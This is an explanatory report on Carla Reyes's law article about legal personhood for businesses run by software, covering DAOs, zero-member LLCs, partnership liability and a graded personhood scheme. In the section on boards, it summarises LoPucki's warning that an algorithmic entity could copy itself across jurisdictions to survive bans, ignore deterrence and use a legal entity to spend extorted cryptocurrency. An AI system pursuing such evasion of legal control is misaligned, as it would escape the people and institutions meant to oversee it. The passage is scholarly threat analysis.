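# Carla Reyes's "Autonomous Corporate Personhood": legal personhood for businesses run by software

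## What does the article ask, and which businesses does it have in mind?

*Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (2021), by Carla L. Reyes, is an article in the *Washington Law Review* about autonomous businesses, which hand some or all of their operations and management to software. American law already treats an ordinary corporation as a person for many purposes, so it can own property, make contracts and go to court. Reyes asks what should happen to that treatment when few or no people are involved in the corporation. She was an assistant professor of law at Southern Methodist University (SMU) when the article appeared, and had earlier practiced in the blockchain group of the law firm Perkins Coie. She is now a full professor, according to SMU's page *Carla L. Reyes*.

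The article begins with a story from the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen's 1986 book, *Rights, Persons and Organizations*. An entrepreneur, Rupert Personless, and several partners incorporate Personless Corporation to make small widgets. It hires workers, opens factories and goes public. The shareholders multiply, the founders retire, and professional managers take effective control. Then the company buys back all of its stock, dismisses every employee and hands management to computers, leaving it with no owners or workers. In Reyes's retelling, Dan-Cohen's point is that this last step changes little in law. The company can still enforce its contracts and property rights, and it must still meet its contractual obligations. It also goes on donating to local charities and backing political candidates whose positions suit its business.

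Dan-Cohen was testing the metaphor of the corporation as an "intelligent machine," which makes lawyers look at how the organization actually works. When they call a corporation a person instead, they can slip into reasoning about it as they would about an individual. Others thought the example too far-fetched to help much. Elizabeth Pollman, a scholar of corporate law, wrote in 2011 that the machine metaphor seemed implausible because it described a corporation with no human involvement.

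Reyes replies that blockchain technology and machine learning now allow "nearly real-life versions" of Personless Corporation. But she has no example of a business with no people involved, and *Autonomous Business Reality*, her companion article of the same year, calls such a business seriously improbable with the technology of the time. Her examples are businesses without professional managers, and a couple without owners. These seem enough to make Dan-Cohen's puzzle a practical one, since it was always about how few people must be removed before the law should take account of the change.

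### The question, and where it came from

Earlier writing had mostly dealt with whether a software-run business can become a legal entity, and had concluded that it can. Shawn Bayern's *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), which summed up several years of work on the question, argues that modern business statutes, particularly those for limited liability companies, can give software the basic capacities of a legal person, such as entering contracts or owning property. Bayern calls this "private-law personhood" and deliberately leaves out constitutional rights. Reyes says in a footnote that she had also avoided taking a side "until now".

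Reyes asks when the law should recognize an artificial system as a person, and where it should then draw the limits of that person's rights. The existing literature had largely answered the first question for businesses, so she focuses mainly on what sort of person an autonomous business should be and which rights it should have, including constitutional rights.

Corporate lawyers distinguish between legal personhood and corporate personality. *Legal personhood* is the status of being able to hold legal rights and duties. For the purposes of a given statute or constitutional clause, a corporation either is a person or it isn't. *Corporate personality* concerns what kind of person the corporation is and which rights follow from that. Reyes takes this usage from the corporate law scholar Stefan Padfield. A good deal of her argument is about personality, despite the article's title.

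The real difficulty with Personless Corporation is constitutional. Scholars agree that corporations can hold some constitutional rights under current American doctrine, but disagree about which ones and how far they reach. Over time, these disputes have moved from property and contract toward speech, political spending and religion. Pollman, whom Reyes cites on this, explains that the Supreme Court has often extended such rights by viewing the corporation as an association whose rights derive from those of the people in it. It is hard to see how a company with no people could have rights of that kind. One could conclude that it has none, or that the derivation was never a good account of corporate rights.

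Reyes announced a series of articles in a footnote to Reyes (2019), *If Rockefeller Were a Coder*, which is about whether blockchain ventures could use the old legal form of the business trust. She hoped the third article in the series would explore what legally recognized blockchain businesses mean for the doctrine of corporate personhood. By 2021 she had expanded the plan, and the finished article also covers the literature on whether artificial intelligence should have legal personhood, which she complains rarely engages with the writing on corporations.

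### Why "should AI be a person?" is the wrong size of question

Reyes criticizes the AI literature. Some of it designs rules for a general AI with true consciousness, which did not exist when she wrote. The rest focuses on how unpredictable and opaque the narrower AI then in use was. She thinks both treat the program in isolation, even though people choose the data, design the computation, decide what to do with the output and perhaps audit the results. She calls these the contextual components. She uses *AI system* to mean the computation together with those components, an idea she had developed with Jeff Ward in 2020.

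The definition narrows the question to when, and how far, an AI system in a particular legal and social setting should hold particular rights and duties. "AI" covers data mining, hand-written expert rules, neural networks, robots and more, in many different uses, so there is little reason to expect one answer about personhood to fit them all. A program that pairs drivers with passengers is in a different position in a company whose board can switch it off than it would be in a venture with no board, even if the code is identical.

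Reyes focuses on the forming and running of corporations. *Personhood for AI coming to a jurisdiction near you*, her short restatement from 2022, starts with Google's dismissal of a software developer who had leaked information about a chatbot and worried that it might be sentient. She then turns to the corporation because it offers an existing legal framework. Corporations were given rights before anyone settled whether they have minds, so a lawyer can make progress here without settling whether software has one. But an answer worked out for businesses may not carry over to a household robot.

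Reyes says she loosely follows a method of working out what a setting needs from the law, comparing those needs with what actually happens there, and then adjusting the rules to close the gap. The comparison requires a survey of real autonomous businesses.

### Smart contracts and DAOs

Most of the unusual businesses in that survey run on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers jointly keep and check without a central operator. A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that acts when preset conditions are met, typically by moving digital assets, and records the result on the blockchain. Reyes stresses that it need not be a legal contract. An ordinary bitcoin payment is a very simple smart contract.

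A *DAO*, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a system of smart contracts that also contains the rules for governing a venture. In the typical arrangement that Reyes describes, the DAO sells tokens for cryptocurrency and stores the proceeds in its smart contracts. When it needs work that code cannot do, such as building a product, outside contractors submit proposals. Token holders vote, and if a proposal passes, the smart contracts release the money. The most famous example was named The DAO. It raised $168 million in 2016 to invest in start-ups, but before it made any investments, a token holder exploited a flaw in the code and took $55 million.

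### The taxonomy

Reyes calls her classification the ABR Taxonomy, after "autonomous business reality". She built it by placing thirteen examples on a map with two axes. *Operational automation* is the use of technology for routine operations, such as moving goods around a warehouse. *Managerial automation* is the use of technology for internal management, such as assigning and supervising work. A business can have a lot of one and little of the other. The combinations fall into three groups and six categories.

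| Group | Category | What software does, and what people still do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Plus | Primarily Operationally Automated | Software handles some routine operations; managers, officers and a board run the company as before | Amazon's warehouse robots |
| Traditional Plus | Managerial Automation Light | Software also replaces some middle management; the board stays in charge | Uber |
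| Distributed Business Entity | Autonomous Mediating Hierarchy | Software runs nearly all operations and replaces professional managers; owners decide directly | MakerDAO, Dash |
| Distributed Business Entity | Mostly Autonomous | The business has no owners; people perform a few remaining tasks | Plantoid |
| Autonomous Entity | Fully Autonomous | Software runs all operations and management; people maintain the code | Metronome |
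| Autonomous Entity | Algorithmic Entity | Software controls everything, and no human can modify it after launch | None that Reyes could find |

Reyes includes the Traditional Plus companies partly to counter some exaggerated claims about technology. She observes that Amazon could replace its warehouse robots with people without having to change its management structure. Uber gives software a slightly larger role. The passenger's app does the work of a taxi dispatcher, and the driver's app tracks where drivers are and whether they have done the work they are paid for. But a board of directors still controls the company, as in any other corporation.

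In corporate theory, a "mediating hierarchy" is the internal governance structure that people accept so that they can produce something together without shirking or taking more than their share. The corporate form normally provides this structure. In an Autonomous Mediating Hierarchy business, software provides it, and the owners make the remaining decisions.

The example Reyes explains most fully is Dash, a cryptocurrency network worth over $1.6 billion in June 2021. Anyone who commits 1,000 units of the currency can run a "masternode", a computer that validates transactions. The reward for each new block of transactions is split between the masternodes (45 percent), the miner who produced the block (45 percent) and a development fund (10 percent). Anyone may propose a project for the fund, and smart contracts pay for the projects that masternode owners approve by vote. Dash also has a conventional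 legal structure. A trust in New Zealand owns a Delaware corporation that employs the core developers, and the masternode operators elect "trust protectors", who appoint the trustee and choose the corporation's board. Reyes points out that this corporation is probably itself a Traditional Plus business, so one venture can contain businesses from two groups.

MakerDAO, the other example in this category, issued DAI, a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one dollar. Reyes put DAI's total value at around $1 billion. In August 2024, after the article came out, MakerDAO became Sky and introduced a successor currency, USDS. A year later, Blockworks' *One year into Sky, adoption lags behind vision* put the two currencies' combined value at over $7.8 billion. In November 2026, holders cashed in more than $2 billion of USDS after an investigation by the news site CoinDesk, though the currency kept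 its one-dollar price (Radar Digital, *USDS loses 40% of supply after US$ 2 billion in redemptions*, 2026). That same month, Sky stopped new borrowing from the older vaults behind DAI. *The history and slow death of Dai* (Tomlin, 2026) treats this as the end of an era.

Token holders still govern the business. In a poll that MakerDAO posted on November 2, 2026, they passed a batch of rule changes with about seven billion SKY tokens in favor. According to Sky Ecosystem's *Resources*, nobody can alter DAI's own smart contract, but people still voted to close off the lending that creates new DAI. So unalterable code at the center of a business does not make it an Algorithmic Entity, as long as humans control enough of what surrounds the code.

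The Plantoid has no owners. It is a metal sculpture of a plant in a public place, with a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) attached. Passers-by who like the sculpture can send cryptocurrency to its digital wallet, and the money belongs to the DAO. Once enough has accumulated, the smart contracts call for proposals from artists for a new Plantoid. People choose the winning proposal and the artist builds the sculpture, but Reyes counts the rest of the business as automated.

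The Plantoid fits a little awkwardly where Reyes puts it. She says that Distributed Business Entities return control to their owners, which is true of Dash but cannot be true of a sculpture that nobody owns. Dash and the Plantoid do share heavy automation of both kinds, with people making a few choices that the code leaves open. That is probably enough to group them in a classification of technology. But whether an entity has owners seems to matter quite a lot when deciding who holds rights, and on whose behalf.

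Metronome was the only Fully Autonomous business that Reyes could identify. An algorithm set the price of its token, MET, smart contracts produced and sold the tokens, and the proceeds stayed in a smart contract for uses specified in the code. No shareholder received a dividend. People still updated the software, which distinguishes Metronome from an Algorithmic Entity, a category Reyes borrows from the law professor Lynn LoPucki. Reyes doubted that Algorithmic Entities would spread soon, because complicated code needs human maintenance. Her doubt was based on the software of 2021, and progress in AI that writes and repairs code weakens it.

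Reyes acknowledges that her map is rough. She placed the businesses on it without a formula, the thirteen examples are a snapshot, and every business she found beyond the Traditional Plus group runs on a blockchain. She thinks these businesses are new in how they affect the gap between owning a company and controlling it, not in their automation, since Amazon automates too. That gap has preoccupied corporate law since Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described it in 1932. Uber's shareholders own the company but do not run it, while masternode owners do both and Metronome had no owner.

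Reyes then uses the taxonomy to explain a disagreement between Bayern and LoPucki. Bayern sees few drawbacks in letting software act through a legal entity, while LoPucki thinks it could lead to catastrophe. According to Reyes, they have different businesses in mind. Bayern is picturing something like Dash, which people still steer, and LoPucki an entity beyond anyone's control. This account may be too tidy. Bayern wrote, in a passage Reyes quotes in her footnotes, that his conclusions covered everything from vending-machine software to a future robot that passes the Turing test. At least part of the disagreement is probably about how dangerous such software would be, whichever category it belongs to. The older literature on corporate rights is about Traditional Plus companies, and nobody had worked out what kind of person a Distributed Business Entity or a Fully Autonomous business should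 be. Reyes sets out to do so.

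## How can software-run businesses become legal entities under existing law?

*Autonomous Corporate Personhood* relies on earlier articles, including one by Reyes, to show that software-run businesses can become legal entities. The routes these articles describe leave very different roles for people. On some readings of the statutes, a company can continue with nobody in it. A partnership needs at least two persons, who can form one without realizing it.

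### A company with no members

Bayern first described the best-known route in 2014. It uses the limited liability company (LLC), a form that shields its owners, or "members", from the company's debts. The members run it under a private contract, the operating agreement, which they can write largely as they like. Bayern's technique has four steps:

1. The founder files the paperwork for an LLC and becomes its only member.
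2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does what a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company any hardware and intellectual property that the program depends on.
4. The founder leaves.

This produces a *zero-member LLC*. The company owns the property and enters into contracts, and the program makes the decisions. The program doesn't need to be sophisticated, and one of Bayern's examples is an online broker of cloud computing. It would need a way to hire a lawyer, though, because a defendant that never answers a lawsuit can lose by default.

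The founder's exit, which leaves the LLC with no members, is the contentious step. Many states base their LLC law on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act (RULLCA). Section 701(a)(3) dissolves an LLC after "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". Bayern concludes that this rule is only a default, which the founder can change before leaving, because it is not among the rules that section 110(c) bars an operating agreement from changing. The official comment to the 2013 version of the act supports this reading, since it treats the causes of dissolution as default rules, except for dissolution by a court or a state agency.

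Bayern adds that even a dissolved company continues to exist during a winding-up period, which can last for years. In that time it can still sue and defend lawsuits.

Matthew Scherer, who has written on the regulation of AI, rejects the technique. According to Bayern, his argument rests largely on statutory definitions. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so Scherer reasons that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. He also reads RULLCA as requiring either members or managers to run the company. More broadly, he predicts that courts would find the result absurd and refuse to allow it.

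Bayern replied in 2019 that statutory definitions alone cannot rule out an LLC without members. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same statute sets out conditions under which a company survives the loss of its last member. RULLCA defines a member-managed company as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so an LLC can fall into that category without meeting any other requirement. Virginia lets an LLC start without members and sets no default deadline for adding one. RULLCA also allows "shelf" companies, which lawyers form and keep until somebody needs them.

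These replies seem to refute the claim that a memberless LLC is a contradiction in terms. They offer weaker support for a company designed never to have members again. A shelf company is meant to have an owner eventually, and Bayern admits that it differs from an autonomous entity. A judge could accept an LLC that temporarily lacks members and still object to one designed to lack them permanently.

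Bayern responds to the charge of absurdity by asking how the question would reach a court. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbors discover who controls the owner and sue. It is hard to say what wrong they have suffered or who should get the house. The seller could hardly take it back and also keep the money. Bayern thinks courts should respond to fraud or other abuse when it occurs, as they do with conventional LLCs. This is a good argument against undoing past sales, but a weaker one against ordering the company to wind up, since that order could leave those sales in place.

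Bayern also offers fallbacks that don't require a memberless company. The founder can create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki calls the zero-member reading questionable but accepts that this pairing works. Alternatively, the founder can keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines 1,000 strangers, each paid a nominal sum to join, under an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any change. Twenty of them are paid a little more to promise always to vote no, so no change can pass.

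Only one state has to allow such an arrangement, because other states generally leave a company's internal governance to the law of the state where it was formed. But legislatures could close this route by amending their LLC statutes. In *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, a student note from Duke's law school, Powell calls the result indirect personhood for the software and points out that such amendments would be easy. Bayern agrees that legislatures could make them, but his claim is about what the present statutes allow.

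### Corporations without boards

Bayern had thought an autonomous corporation impossible because corporation statutes require a board of directors made up of natural persons. LoPucki argues that in Delaware this is only a default rule. Section 141(a) of the state's corporation law puts a board in charge "except as may be otherwise provided" in the law or the company's certificate of incorporation. To test this, LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation with a certificate that gave it no board and made an LLC its manager. Delaware's Secretary of State granted the charter.

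LoPucki designs a pair of corporations that manage each other, with one algorithm making the decisions for both. Subsidiary Corporation issues all its shares to Parent Corporation, and Parent issues none. A founder might later claim to own Parent, since a few courts have recognized ownership without issued shares. To avoid this, LoPucki would use another company as the founder, which would give up any claim and then dissolve. LoPucki thinks similar designs would probably work under the main American statutes for other business forms.

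The test corporation is modest evidence because a filing office's acceptance of a certificate does not show how a judge would treat the company in a dispute. BA 230 was also a test of whether a corporation could do without a board, a smaller step than doing without people.

LoPucki meant this analysis as a warning. Bayern saw "few systematic downsides" in allowing such entities, since software can already do most of the same things with one willing human or company to act for it. LoPucki answers that removing the human makes the business more dangerous. Almost any human controller would refuse to do some things, while an algorithm might do anything to reach its goal. The threat of prison or of losing friends can deter a human but not a program. An algorithmic entity can also copy itself easily. If ten jurisdictions each had a 90 percent chance of banning such entities, one with a copy in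 all ten would, on average, survive in one of them.

The legal entity matters to LoPucki's argument because it gives the software an identity. A program could extort cryptocurrency without an entity, but LoPucki thinks it would struggle to spend the proceeds in the ordinary economy. With an entity, it could open a bank account, lease a building, or sue a supplier.

LoPucki thinks the deeper problem is that governments compete for company registrations. A business can register in one place, operate almost anywhere else, and remain under the company law of the place where it registered. Governments want the registration fees, which supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s, so they have reason to ask few questions, including about who controls a company. An entity facing a ban could also move its registration without moving its operations. LoPucki concludes that governments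 would have to end this competition to control such entities effectively. Bayern relies on the same ability to register in one place and operate in another when he says that one friendly state is enough.

The point about deterrence seems too strong for software that is trying to make money, because fines and seizures would still take resources it needs. Arbel and co-authors (2026) build on this idea by proposing an "A-corp", which would have human owners but AI managers and would hold the computing power and other resources the AIs need. They expect such companies to respond rationally to legal liability. But LoPucki's entities have no human owners, so the proposal offers little reassurance about them.

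The details partly support Reyes's view that the two scholars have different businesses in mind. Bayern allowed that people might have to maintain the code, which LoPucki's definition rules out. Reyes also thinks the choice of legal form matters. Bayern could easily set constitutional rights aside because he concentrated on LLCs, but those rights become central with an autonomous corporation. LoPucki's list of an algorithmic entity's rights includes free speech and spending on political campaigns. Still, LoPucki directly answers Bayern's point about human collaborators, so on that issue they disagree about the same case.

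### The business trust

In her own contribution to the earlier debate, Reyes looks back to the nineteenth-century oil business. John D. Rockefeller wanted to combine refineries across several states, but the corporation laws of the time capped a company's capital, generally limited its life to 25 years, and could bar it from doing business outside its home state. His solution, fully unveiled in 1882, was the Standard Oil Trust, which joined some forty companies under a single group of trustees.

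In a business trust, trustees hold and manage property for beneficiaries. The common-law version is created by agreement and needs no filing with the state. In *If Rockefeller Were a Coder*, Reyes argues that today's company statutes constrain blockchain ventures much as older ones constrained Standard Oil, and that the business trust, which Standard Oil used, could help them too. They would gain limited liability, perpetual existence and legal personhood, and could keep their unusual governance. In *Autonomous Business Reality*, Reyes adds that the business trust suits blockchain businesses whether or not they involve humans.

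That last claim is doubtful. In a typical DAO, the property would presumably be the cryptocurrency in the smart contracts, and the token holders would be the natural beneficiaries. A trustee is harder to find. The smart contracts hold and manage the assets, but existing law does not treat a program as a person that can own things. If the code has to be the trustee, it seems to need the legal capacity that the trust was supposed to provide. Rockefeller's trust had human trustees, and Dash's New Zealand trust has an appointed trustee. Beneficiaries can also be a problem, because many tokens carry votes but no share of any profit, and the Plantoid sculpture has no owners.

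Reyes was more cautious in *The Contractarian Joint Venture* (2025), written with Christine Hurt, a colleague at SMU. Reyes and Hurt think the American business trust may be impractical for DAOs, whose members could be anywhere, because the law varies by state. Many states have a statute for business trusts, while many others recognize only the common-law form.

### Partnership by accident

People who run a DAO without choosing a legal form may still form a general partnership. Most American jurisdictions follow some version of the Revised Uniform Partnership Act (RUPA). Under section 202(a), two or more persons form a general partnership when they associate "to carry on as co-owners a business for profit", whether or not they intend to. Courts look for shared management and a claim on the profits and losses. They do not require a written agreement, and they may find a partnership even if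 the parties deny being partners. Each partner is personally liable for the business's debts.

Someone who buys a token and votes on a few software updates could be surprised to face a claim later for losses that strangers caused. Reyes and Hurt argue that this liability conflicts with a basic principle of partnership law. Because partners face such heavy liability, people are supposed to be able to choose their partners. DAO participants often do not know one another's names, and they come and go as tokens change hands.

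The risk became more concrete in March 2023, when a federal court in California refused to dismiss *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a lawsuit that users had brought over a blockchain trading and lending service. The users alleged that the token holders were partners in a business that earned profits from its margin trading and lending products, and the judge found this plausible. That standard is easy to meet, because at this stage a court takes the alleged facts as true and asks only whether they would amount to a partnership.

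A federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, had taken a similar view in 2022 when it sued the related Ooki DAO. It described the organization as an association of the token holders who had voted their tokens. On that theory, voting makes someone a member, so a cautious holder would do better not to vote, even though the organization governs itself by votes.

Reyes and Hurt count *Sarcuni* among at least three cases in which courts have held that DAO participants created a partnership, but their own account of the cases supports a weaker claim. The second case concerns Tornado Cash, software for making blockchain transactions more private, which the US Treasury put on its sanctions list in 2022. The Treasury treated the founders, the developers and the DAO as one organization, and a district court agreed in 2023. A federal appeals court reversed that decision in 2024 on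 other grounds and declined to decide whether any such organization existed. In the third case, about a DAO called PoolTogether, the court only hinted at a partnership. The risk of partnership liability is real, but none of these rulings finally established that a token holder owed money as a partner.

### A venture that rests on contract alone

Securities law helps explain why DAOs get into this position. Under the Supreme Court's 1946 decision in *SEC v. Howey*, people buy a security when they invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. A DAO can try to avoid the last element by giving its token holders a real part in management. But shared management is also a mark of partnership, so a DAO that does this is more likely to fall under partnership law.

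Reyes and Hurt look for a way between the two in a Delaware case, *Symbiont.io v. Ipreo Holdings* (2021). The parties had formed a joint venture, and courts have traditionally applied partnership law to joint ventures. Their detailed agreement waived fiduciary duties, the obligations of loyalty and care that partners normally owe one another, and the court applied the agreement instead of the usual partnership rules. Reyes and Hurt propose that a DAO could likewise become a joint venture by adopting a formal governance contract, without relying on an entity statute. They hope this would spare participants both personal liability and partnership duties, and keep the venture outside securities law.

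The case is a promising start for the part about duties. It concerned what sophisticated businesses owed each other after negotiating a contract. A person who loses money because of a DAO's faulty code may never have agreed to its governance terms, and a ruling about loyalty between contracting parties does not settle what that outsider can recover. A statute protects the members of an LLC. Reyes and Hurt also suggest amending RUPA to presume that a DAO is not a partnership, which would address the problem more directly.

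### Statutes written for DAOs

Some states have tried to give DAOs their own legal form, partly to attract blockchain businesses. States did something similar in Rockefeller's time. Reyes recounts that they responded to the business trust by making their corporation laws more flexible, and that Standard Oil reorganized as a New Jersey holding company in 1899.

Vermont acted first, with a law that lets an LLC put some or all of its operating rules into blockchain software and have them count legally. In 2021, Wyoming passed a law that recognizes a "DAO LLC", a company whose founding documents declare it to be a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), and allows it to be managed by smart contract. Tennessee's 2022 law follows Wyoming's model, with changes to suit DAOs already in business.

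Reyes and Hurt do not think these laws solve the problem. Some require founders to publicly identify the managing smart contract when they form the company, which many developers consider impractical. LLC laws also tend to make members choose between anonymity and full legal rights. Some DAOs get around this by naming a few people as formal members and giving everyone else economic interests as tokens, but this leaves the other participants in a weak legal position. Delaware has no special DAO statute, but its ordinary LLC is popular because public filings need not name the members and because members can define their duties to one another by contract.

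Other DAOs have considered alternatives to the LLC. One is Colorado's limited cooperative association, which combines limited liability with cooperative governance. A DAO that only maintains software might become an unincorporated nonprofit association, but its members' protection from its debts varies by state. Most states that recognize such associations only at common law do not treat them as separate from their members, so the members may have to pay the debts. Some organizers have used Cayman Islands foundations or Singapore companies.

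The statutes seem most useful to groups of people who want to work together through software without risking their own property. In June 2019, dOrg became the first company to form under Vermont's law. It has little in common with a zero-member LLC. Reyes describes it as a cooperative of freelance software engineers, who own and control the business and divide the profits according to how much each has worked.

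## How much legal personhood should each kind of business have?

In law, dOrg and a zero-member LLC are the same kind of company. Reyes thinks the law should not give businesses with such different roles for people the same bundle of rights. Her argument runs roughly as follows, with "natural people" meaning human beings:

1. Legal personhood for an artificial system is a means to an end, so the system should get the rights and duties that serve that end in its setting.
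2. The debates over AI and over corporations share three such ends: protecting natural people, upholding social values, and legal convenience.
3. Which rights and duties serve them depends on what the software does in a business and how closely people own and control it.
4. The three groups in the taxonomy differ in both respects.
5. So the law should give the three groups different amounts of personhood.

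Reyes devotes most of the argument to the fourth premise, supporting it by matching each group with a view of AI and one or two theories of the corporation.

### Three views of AI

The simplest view is that AI is *property*, a tool that belongs to somebody. People who hold this view tend to reserve personhood for beings with qualities like consciousness or free will. Reyes thought the software of 2021 was far from having such qualities. In 1987 a Maryland court compared the singing robots at Chuck E. Cheese restaurants to an "embellished juke-box".

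At the other extreme, Reyes places the *hybrid social person*, a system that people respond to as a social actor although it lacks the characteristics of a human being. The law professor Ryan Calo calls the quality that draws this response "social valence". Some scholars would give social robots limited legal protection for the sake of humans, because mistreating a lifelike machine might harden people to real harm.

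AI can also be a *conduit* through which people act, either by letting it stand in for them or by using it to coordinate a large group. Reyes thinks scholars have studied this case least and that it raises the hardest questions. If people speak through a program, do they keep their right to free speech? Can they escape a duty by leaving it to the program?

### Three theories of the corporation

Under the *artificial entity* theory, also called the concession theory, a corporation exists only because a state statute allows it to, and the state may regulate what it has created. The *aggregate* theory treats the corporation as an association of its shareholders. Shareholders keep their individual rights when they join together, so the corporation can assert those rights for them. Under the *real entity* theory, the corporation exists in its own right, separate from its founders, shareholders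 and managers.

The Supreme Court has moved among these theories without settling on one. Even if it did settle on one, that might not determine much about which rights corporations have. Reyes cites the law professor Reuven Avi-Yonah, who finds the real entity theory in both the majority opinion and the dissent in *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision that protected corporate political spending. The majority concluded that corporations have the same speech rights as individuals, while the dissent thought corporations' special characteristics justified narrower rights.

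Reyes identifies three needs by asking what purposes the theories of corporate personhood serve. The artificial entity theory lets the state make corporations serve the public, and the aggregate theory protects the people inside them. The third need is convenience, since treating the corporation as one person lets a customer sue it without suing every shareholder. She admits she cannot tell which needs drive the real entity theory.

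These needs are very broad. "Protecting natural people" covers both the members of a business, who may want it to have more rights, and the outsiders it might hurt, who may want it to have fewer. The needs alone could support almost any amount of personhood, so the amount depends on the matching.

### The three grades

Reyes calls the result the Autonomous Corporate Personhood Spectrum.

| Group | View of AI | Theories of the corporation | Grade | Main reason |
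|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Plus | Property | Artificial entity and real entity | Restricted | Software is only a tool, so the corporation's status stays the same |
| Distributed Business Entity | Conduit for human action | Aggregate and real entity | Full | People make decisions together through the software and should keep their rights |
| Autonomous Entity | Hybrid social person | Artificial entity | Limited | The business has few or no people to represent, and outsiders need protection |

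The three levels of personhood, from least to most, are limited, restricted (which ordinary corporations have now), and full. A business's level depends on its ties to people, not on how automated it is. A corporation that replaced its managers with software and let its shareholders make decisions directly would gain rights, but it would lose most of its rights if it then got rid of the shareholders.

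Reyes argues that the warehouse robots at Amazon, a Traditional Plus company, are equipment just like the packaging they move. The aggregate theory fits such companies badly because their shareholders have little role in running them. The other two theories fit better, because Amazon owes its corporate form to a state statute and has economic and social power beyond that of the individuals who make it up. Courts already apply these two theories to large corporations, so they have no reason to change anything because of the robots.

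Reyes calls this grade of personhood "restricted" because corporations lack some human rights. In 1906, for example, the Supreme Court held that a corporation has a right against unreasonable searches but not against self-incrimination. She claims only that Traditional Plus companies should have whatever personhood other corporations have, and she doesn't defend the current doctrine.

Critics of the aggregate theory often object that shareholders don't really take part in the corporation that claims their rights. This objection is weaker for a Distributed Business Entity, because its owners vote on spending. Reyes also considers such a business a real entity, since its software could hold the venture together before anyone incorporated it.

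The article does not list the extra rights that "full" personhood would include, so a reader cannot tell whether a business like Dash could refuse to hand over incriminating records. Reyes's shorter versions are more cautious. In *What Can Autonomous Corporations Teach Us About Legal Personhood?*, an April 2021 preview on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, she sees strong arguments for "fuller" rights than Traditional Plus corporations have. By 2022, she wanted the people directing such a business to enjoy "as much of their own personhood as possible". This seems easier to defend because it concerns people's rights. But those people can already speak and go to court as individuals, so the position still needs an argument that the business must have those rights too.

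Reyes would give Autonomous Entities the least legal personhood. She compares Metronome, which set its token's price according to demand, to a robot that senses its surroundings and acts on them. She concedes that nobody will relate to such a business as they would to a person or a pet. But corporations already present themselves as social actors, for instance by supporting causes, and she thinks an incorporated Autonomous Entity would acquire the same social status. An Autonomous Entity has no group of people whose rights it could assert. In her view, its software was at most somebody's property or computer agent before incorporation, so it exists as an entity only because the state allows it to.

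### When the business injures someone

The article's example of limited personhood is an Autonomous Entity whose widgets injure consumers, who can sue the entity because it is a legal person. Reyes says that if the entity has not done enough to meet the formal requirements of corporate law, the law might treat it as its developers' property instead. She hopes this would discourage people from using such entities as a shield when they expect to cause harm.

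The following comparison uses invented figures and ignores legal costs and other creditors. One consumer suffers a $2 million injury, and the entity has $50,000 in assets and no shareholders.

| Legal treatment | What the consumer recovers |
|---|---|
| Limited personhood, no insurance | $50,000, or 2.5 percent |
| Limited personhood, with a $1 million policy that covers the injury | $1,050,000, or 52.5 percent |
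| Developers' property, and the developers are liable and can pay | $2,000,000 |
| Developers' property, but the developers are not liable | Possibly nothing |

In 2022, Reyes added insurance to her proposal, suggesting that an Autonomous Entity might have the capacity to be sued and to contract for insurance, but no other rights. This would allow the entity to buy insurance without requiring it to, and an entity with only $50,000 to lose has little financial reason to pay for protection against a $2 million claim. Taken literally, the suggestion would also prevent the entity from owning the $50,000 or selling a widget. Reyes presumably means to leave it the ordinary capacities that a business needs, but then limited personhood looks a lot like Bayern's private-law personhood with an express denial of constitutional rights.

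If the entity is property, the consumer's claim depends on whether the developers are liable. Owning something does not automatically make a person liable for every injury it causes, so she would have to show that the developers were careless or rely on the rules that make manufacturers and sellers pay for defective products. She could often bring the same claim against them under limited personhood, because American law generally holds people responsible for their own wrongs even when they act through a company.

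So threatening to treat the entity as property may add less than it seems to. The threat also applies to developers who neglect the formalities, who may not be the ones who underfund the company. A careful developer could file every document, put $50,000 into the company and walk away.

### Do the businesses fit the argument?

The objections below are original to this report, except for the arguments credited to Nadia Banteka and to Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant.

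Reyes justifies full personhood by pointing to owners who take part in management. Yet she also grants it to the Mostly Autonomous category, where businesses such as the Plantoid have no owners whose rights they could assert. She could reply that participation is what counts, since people still choose the artist for each new sculpture. The 2022 post supports this reading because it refers to people who take part in management and operations, without mentioning owners.

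The reply preserves the category but weakens the theory behind it. Employees and customers also take part in ordinary corporations, but the aggregate theory does not usually derive a corporation's rights from them. Occasionally choosing an artist is also a weak basis for the most generous grade of personhood. It would probably be better to move ownerless businesses down the spectrum, or to grade each business by how much its people decide.

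Another problem is that all three theories are about corporations, but MakerDAO and the Plantoid are DAOs, and Dash relies on a trust. Reyes partly anticipates this by saying that her conclusions apply to such businesses "if formed as corporations". That is a fair reply for a proposal about future law, but the condition is awkward for Dash. Its corporation, probably a Traditional Plus business, would get only restricted personhood, while the features that earn full personhood belong to the network of voting owners, which is not the corporation.

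Reyes's treatment of limited liability raises a further problem. She rejects the artificial entity theory for Distributed Business Entities because they do not rely enough on the state. She says their technology provides functions that people normally seek through incorporation, including limited liability, perpetual existence and "capital lock-in", which stops owners from withdrawing their investment at will. Code can provide some of these functions, since a smart contract can refuse a withdrawal and keep running after its founders leave.

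Limited liability is different, because it limits what a court will let a creditor take. If a DAO's faulty product injures a passer-by, code cannot stop a judge from ordering the token holders to pay, and the partnership cases show that this risk is real. Reyes could answer that customers may agree in advance to claim only against the assets in the smart contract, and that anonymous token holders are hard to find. But the passer-by made no such agreement, and being hard to find is not a legal defense. A Distributed Business Entity therefore needs the state to protect its token holders from strangers' claims. The artificial entity theory then applies to it too, and the state has a stronger case for attaching conditions to its rights.

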